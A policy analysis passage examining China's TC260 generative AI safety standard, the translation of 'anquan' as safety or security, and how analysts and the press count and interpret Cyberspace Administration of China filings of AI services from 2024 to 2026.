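GB/T 45652-2025 also helps to settle whether companies must include more foreign-language content in their training data. CSET wrote in its November 2023 summary of the first draft that they would have to, but left this claim out of its summary of TC260-003. The first draft called for several sources in each language and a reasonable match between domestic and foreign sources. The final text requires companies that use foreign data to combine it with a reasonable proportion of domestic data in the same training batch, so it limits reliance on foreign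 data and does not require companies to use more of it.

### Whether companies will comply

CSET's doubt about enforcement, which it had already raised in its December 2025 overview, is more convincing for training data than for output. Regulators can question a chatbot before they let it launch, but they cannot read all its training data. Much of the data inspection procedure relies on the company's own records, such as its assessments of each source, its contracts with suppliers and its filtering logs.

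Some evidence suggests that the output rules affect models. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) describes a small test in which the researcher Alex Colville asked three Chinese models, in English, to recommend Uyghur cultural exchange programmes. Models from Zhipu and DeepSeek recommended none and praised the government's work for ethnic cultures. Alibaba's Qwen3 named some programmes but added government-sponsored ones. Colville reached DeepSeek's model through an outside provider, so its answer probably came from training rather than a filter in DeepSeek's app. One question to three models cannot show how well companies comply overall, and these companies might have trained their models this way even without the standard.

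### "Safety" or "security"

The Chinese word 安全 (anquan) means both "safety" and "security". TC260's own English title for the standard is "Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service", but CSET chose "safety" for all four versions. CSET explains in a note that it uses "safety" for preventing accidents and unforeseen problems and "security" for preventing deliberate abuse or sabotage, and that it considers the standard to be mainly about safety. The full Chinese title of the national standard contains 安全 twice, and CSET translates the word both ways, as "Cybersecurity Technology - Basic Safety Requirements".

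"Safety" suggests accident prevention to an English reader and, to people who work on AI, often means keeping powerful systems under human control. "Security" suggests protection against hackers or, in a Chinese government document, against threats to the state. Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 adopted standard Basic Requirements for Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025) uses "security" and classifies the standard as cybersecurity regulation, so a reader might not expect it to include rules on discrimination or copyright. "Security" had appeared earlier in English translations of Chinese AI documents, including DigiChina's *Key Chinese Think Tank’s “AI Security White Paper” (Excerpts)* (2019).

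CSET's distinction works for many of the clauses. When a chatbot insults a minority or criticises the Communist Party, its maker usually did not intend it to, so the answer is an unforeseen problem. CSET switches to "security" for leaks and software vulnerabilities. But the distinction is based on how a problem arises, and readers also need to know what counts as a problem.

Three of the 31 risks are plainly political: inciting subversion, endangering national security or the national image, and promoting separatism or undermining national unity. Others, such as terrorist propaganda, ethnic hatred and obscenity, cover content that many countries also restrict, though officials can stretch these categories. The whole "core socialist values" class accounts for 1,600 of the 2,500 keywords that the quotas assign. CSET's summary of the May 2024 draft describes the draft's main purpose as preventing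 "content the Communist Party finds objectionable", which an English reader would be unlikely to guess from the word "safety".

China Media Project argues that the ambiguity has misled Western observers. It cites Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who wrote that "China cares about the same safety risks as us", and Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, who saw a surprising consensus on safeguards after leading Chinese AI companies signed a safety pledge in December 2024. Ten of the 17 signatories had contributed to the TC260 standards, so China Media Project thinks they probably understood "safety" in the pledge much as the standards do.

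Its best evidence is a set of sample test questions that was marketed as a supplement to the standard and partly written by a body that helped draft it. They treat advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power, and Taiwan's democratisation as a threat to national unity. The questions show how at least one of the drafters interpreted the standard's categories, though they are not part of the standard itself.

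The argument goes too far in places. China Media Project contrasts the Chinese questions with ordinary tests on subjects such as suicide, but harm to a person's physical or mental health is one of the 31 risks. Chinese companies can also share Western concerns about catastrophic risks while following domestic rules on political speech, so the standard does not show that they lack such concerns. Still, it shows that passing a Chinese "safety" assessment is little evidence that a model is safe in Clark's sense, especially because TC260 removed the clause on long-term risks.

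"Safety" is a reasonable translation in most individual clauses but a poor label for the whole standard. It also hides a legal connection. China Law Translate translates a term in Article 17 of the Interim Measures as "security assessments", while CSET translates the same Chinese term in TC260-003 as "safety assessments", so an English reader could easily take them for two separate duties.

CSET's translation of the draft training-data standard uses "safety", "security" or "safety and security" for the same Chinese word, at the translator's discretion. This suits each sentence better, but readers can't tell where the Chinese repeats the word.

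### Copies in AGORA

Besides the Interim Measures, the AGORA archive holds at least two of the TC260 texts in CSET's translation. Each comes with a credit and a link to the original translation. AGORA warns that its copies may omit footnotes and translators' notes. Its copy of CSET's TC260-003 translation omits the note on "safety" and "security", so readers can't tell that CSET had to choose between the two words.

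Copying also introduced errors. Part of a footnote about the borders of mainland China has ended up in the sentence on long-term risks, between "exercise" and "caution". This makes the passage on AI that might deceive humans or copy itself hard to follow. In the copy of CSET's May 2024 draft, the chapter on model safety and the chapter after it are both numbered 2, instead of 6 and 7.

The archive's dates also need checking. AGORA lists the Interim Measures as proposed in July 2024, a year after their enactment. Its entry for the May 2024 draft describes the standard as not yet enacted, based on a copy from 5 December 2024. The entry includes advice to check the official source for a newer version, but that source is in Chinese.

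## Counting the filed services, 2024 to 2026

The CAC's lists show which companies have filed a service as the translated rules and standards require. Western analysts were using such lists before China had generative AI rules. The CAC released its first thirty algorithm filings in August 2022, and a Carnegie Endowment (2022) commentary noted that they included algorithms from Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance. The lists have since grown to thousands of entries, and two English-language projects have turned them into datasets.

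### From notices to spreadsheets

The CAC published its first list of generative AI filings on 2 April 2024. According to DataGuidance's *China*, a news item for compliance lawyers, each entry gave the model's name, the organisation that filed it, its territory and its number.

Beijing's October 2026 notice, one of the provincial notices that feed this list, added six services and brought the city's total to 325, according to Qianlong's *北京新增6款已完成备案的生成式人工智能服务* (2026). The web version seems to present the list as an image, so anyone building a dataset has to transcribe it. The CAC has updated the national list about every two months since mid-2025, and Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* logs the updates in English. Deep synthesis filings come out in separate batches, so a full dataset has to combine the two series.

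The entry for a model from Alibaba's logistics company Cainiao has the number "ZheJiang-CaiNiaoWuLiuDaMoXing-20240116", which contains the province, the model's name in Roman letters and what looks like a date. Deep synthesis entries have a 21-digit number instead. They also name the product that uses the algorithm and its main purpose, according to *China TMT* (2025), a newsletter from the law firm Bird & Bird. Neither kind of entry gives the model's size, number of users or test results.

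### Trivium's 3,739 tools

Kendra Schaefer collected both series into one spreadsheet. Trivium China's *Seeking the next DeepSeek* reports that it contained 3,739 "generative algorithmic tools" as of April 2025, with 3,234 from the deep synthesis lists and 505 from the generative AI lists. The spreadsheet has the Chinese text of each entry and a machine translation. Schaefer added the tool's sector, any well-known parent company, whether the owner had ties to the state and, where possible, a link to the source. Anyone can download the file, and she asked readers to send corrections.

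The "tools" in these records range from DeepSeek's language model to an algorithm that makes product pictures for online shops. The records contain 2,353 company names, or about 2,000 companies after Schaefer accounted for subsidiaries. Alibaba and its affiliate Ant had 66 records, Tencent 52 and the games company NetEase 37, while DeepSeek and Moonshot had three each. A company with many apps and subsidiaries files more often, so the number of records is a poor measure of how good its models are.

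To find the more serious developers, Schaefer counted only tools offered to other businesses through a programming interface, which left 1,104 tools from about 650 companies. The filter is rough because a company can also sell access to a slightly modified copy of someone else's model. Schaefer suspected that most of the 971 records with "large model" in their names were for such copies.

Schaefer had DeepSeek's model assign each tool to a single sector, then checked 500 of the assignments. She found them fairly accurate but gave no error rate. Multimedia tools (1,114) and general-purpose AI (939) made up about 55 percent of the total, and they would still lead even if many labels were wrong. The counts for small categories are less reliable. Schaefer was surprised that agriculture had only 11 tools, but a few wrong labels could change that number a lot.

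About 22 percent of the tools (834) belonged to organisations with ties to the state. Schaefer identified these organisations through batch queries to Chinese government databases and warned of false matches. The definition includes companies in which a state fund holds a small minority stake, but Huawei and ByteDance count as private, so the 22 percent does not measure how much the state controls. The report also makes at least one arithmetic error, giving the three state telecoms companies a total of 75 tools when their separate figures of 41, 38 and 6 add up to 85.

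Foreign companies had 19 records, or 0.5 percent. Schaefer found 13 such companies and thought she might have missed some joint ventures. Most had added a feature, such as IKEA's shopping assistant, to a product they already sold in China. Only the Australian design company Canva offered its tool to other businesses. All 19 records have the 21-digit numbers used for algorithm filing, which suggests that none of these companies had yet been through the harder generative AI procedure.

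In July 2026 the CAC announced filings for seven services that run on mobile phones, including Apple Intelligence, according to Xinhua's *7款提供手机端侧生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026). By November, Apple's filing also covered tablets and laptops.

### Reconciling the totals

Trivium's count of 3,739 tools is several thousand higher than the CAC's own figures. The official figures for 31 March 2025, which Bird & Bird reported, explain most of the gap. By then, 346 services had completed generative AI filing, and local regulators had registered another 159 applications. The total of 505 matches the number of generative AI records in Schaefer's spreadsheet.

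Of the 3,739 records, 346, or about 9 percent, were for services that had passed the demanding national procedure. Another 159 were for services that had gone through the lighter local one, and the remaining 3,234 were only algorithm filings.

The two series also overlap. Companies usually complete algorithm filing before they start generative AI filing, so the same chatbot can appear in both. There could be hundreds of such cases, though Schaefer expected "a few duplicates".

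The same distinction applies to growth. Schaefer wrote that the CAC was approving 250 to 300 new tools a month, but in the first quarter of 2025 the official totals rose by only 44 filings and 54 local registrations, or about 33 a month combined. Nearly all the rest must have been algorithm filings.

The CAC's running totals for the generative AI lists are as follows.

| Date | Generative AI filings | Local registrations |
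|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 64 | no figure |
| 31 December 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| 31 March 2025 | 346 | 159 |
| 1 November 2025 | 611 | 306 |
| 31 December 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 30 June 2026 | 988 | 598 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

The earliest figure comes from a CAC report that Cui (2025) summarises in *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges*. The figures for the end of 2024 are in Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List*, and those for November 2025 are in a later issue of Bird & Bird's *China TMT*. The June 2026 figures are from Yicai's *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026).

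The 2025 figures are consistent. Adding that year's 446 filings to the earlier 302 gives 748, and adding its 330 local registrations to the earlier 105 gives 435. The 748 filings include the 64 services filed by the end of 2023, although MLex dates them "from April 2024", when the CAC first published its list.

The latest count is in the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a notice dated 20 November. It adds 133 filings and 224 local registrations for September and October. In the first ten months of 2026, 497 services completed filing and local regulators registered 520 applications. Both numbers exceed the totals for all of 2025.

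Each new total in 2026 is exactly the previous total plus the new entries. Either no service withdrew its filing in those ten months, or the CAC does not subtract any that did, so the 1,245 is best read as the number of services that have ever completed filing. For the same reason, Schaefer's description of her 3,739 tools as "operating in China" may be too strong.

### How the press and local governments use the numbers

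News reports often drop these distinctions. TechNode's *China approves 346 generative AI services under national registration scheme* (2025) uses "approves", while China Daily's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025), a Xinhua story about the same announcement, uses the more literal "filed". "Approves" fairly describes what happened to those 346, because the authorities test such models before launch, but it would be misleading for the thousands of algorithm filings in Trivium's total.

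China Daily's *China tops global AI development with 1,509 large models* (2025) gives a third kind of count, of models "released" in China by July 2025. Fewer than 611 services had completed filing by then. The larger figure presumably includes research models and others that nobody had to file.

Cities use the count to advertise themselves. In January 2026, the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026) put the city's filed models at over 200, or 30 percent of the national total. It also counted 147 registered applications and gave Beijing 35 percent of filings and registrations combined. These shares don't match the CAC's year-end totals, by which Beijing had 34 percent of registrations. With 30 percent of filings and 34 percent of registrations, its combined share could not be 35 percent. The city probably used an older national total for at least one of its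 shares. By late October its 325 filings were about 26 percent of the national total.

Some local governments also pay companies to file. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab found that dozens of cities in the five leading provinces offered one-time rewards of 500,000 to 5 million yuan (about $71,500 to $715,000) per filing. Shanghai's Xuhui District raised its reward from 2 million to 5 million yuan between 2023 and 2025. For comparison, the AI company MiniMax reported spending about $535,000 on rented computing to train its M1 model. A developer's full costs are much higher, but the reward is large enough to affect where a company files and whether it files a minor model at all.

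Schaefer found almost 80 percent of tools in Beijing, Guangdong, Shanghai, Zhejiang and Jiangsu, and Qian found over 80 percent of model development and deployment in the same five places. Talent and company headquarters are concentrated there, but so is the money for rewards, and the lists don't show how much each of these two factors contributes to the clustering.

### Qian's 6,000 records

Qian's ChinaTalk article *China's AI Landscape* analysed more than 6,000 records up to November 2025. The generative AI part builds on Trivium's earlier work, so agreement between the two is not fully independent evidence. Qian warns that the datasets are not perfectly clean and may miss some entries.

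The official totals for 1 November 2025 add up to 917 generative AI filings and local registrations. If Qian's data match these totals, more than 5,000 of the records must be deep synthesis filings. Qian uses the generative AI records to see who builds and deploys models, and the deep synthesis records to see what the leading developers offer the public.

Private companies led in building and deploying models every year from 2023. State-affiliated organisations became more active but stayed behind, and many worked on specialised products. For instance, Tongji University's civil engineering college filed a model called CivilGPT, public hospitals deployed five medical assistants, and state-controlled banks deployed seven customer service assistants.

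Qian counts three models from China Mobile and five from China Telecom, whereas Schaefer had found 41 and 38 tools, respectively. Both counts can be right, because Qian counted models on the generative AI list, while Schaefer also included every filed algorithm. Quoting either figure without its definition could make the same company look marginal or very active.

The records leave out most of what happens to a model after its first filing. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models share a single "DeepSeek" entry, and the many versions of Alibaba's Qwen and Moonshot's Kimi are not listed separately either. Qian found that leading developers filed fewer new models in 2025, but they could easily have been improving their existing models faster than before. The records also omit military research, services offered only abroad, and systems that companies use internally.

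The dates also do not reliably show when a company built something, since review usually takes two to five months. Qian found that deployments rose about three months after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and new models about six months after. This fits reports that companies rushed to use DeepSeek's model or compete with it, but the lists do not record why anyone filed, and the local rewards were growing in the same period.

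### DeepSeek and the idea of a planned race

After DeepSeek surprised Western observers in early 2025, Schaefer used her dataset to argue that it was "more of an inevitability than an anomaly", because so many Chinese companies were competing to build general-purpose models. The data support the claim that DeepSeek had many competitors, but they don't show that its success was inevitable, because a list of entrants contains no information about quality. Nothing in DeepSeek's three records would have distinguished it from hundreds of others beforehand.

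Schaefer's forecast that China might well produce more important models has held up better. Moonshot, which also had three records in April 2025, led in models with downloadable weights by late 2026. NetEase, which had 37 records, had no comparable success.

She also forecast that competition would move from basic models to applications, and that the lists would show it. Local registrations, which cover applications built on filed models, rose sixfold between March 2025 and October 2026, while filings rose about three and a half times. This fits her forecast, but she also expected new general-purpose models to appear more slowly, and filings did not slow down. The totals can't show whether general-purpose models did, because a filing may cover either a general-purpose model or one designed for a single industry.

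Qian used the records to argue against the claim that China is running a centrally planned race towards artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work. In Qian's account, private companies are pursuing many different commercial products while local governments compete to attract those companies. The evidence that the products vary is good. Big internet companies add AI to their shopping, office and video apps, and startups often concentrate on general models or on fields such as healthcare. DeepSeek and Moonshot are among the minority of companies whose founders have spoken of general intelligence as a long-term goal.

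But this picture partly reflects the filing rules. They cover services for the public, which private internet companies are the most likely to offer, and leave out the military and internal projects where the state's role might be greatest. A company's research towards general intelligence would appear in the lists only if it became a public service, so its absence doesn't show that the company has no such ambition.

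The lists also identify who filed a service, but not who paid for it or told the company to build it. Qian's best evidence of decentralisation, the local reward schemes, comes from outside the filing records. There is also some central direction. Schaefer notes that in February 2025 Premier Li Qiang urged state-owned companies to spend more on AI. The datasets are good evidence that state organisations don't build most of China's public AI services, but much weaker evidence of how far Beijing steers the private companies that do.
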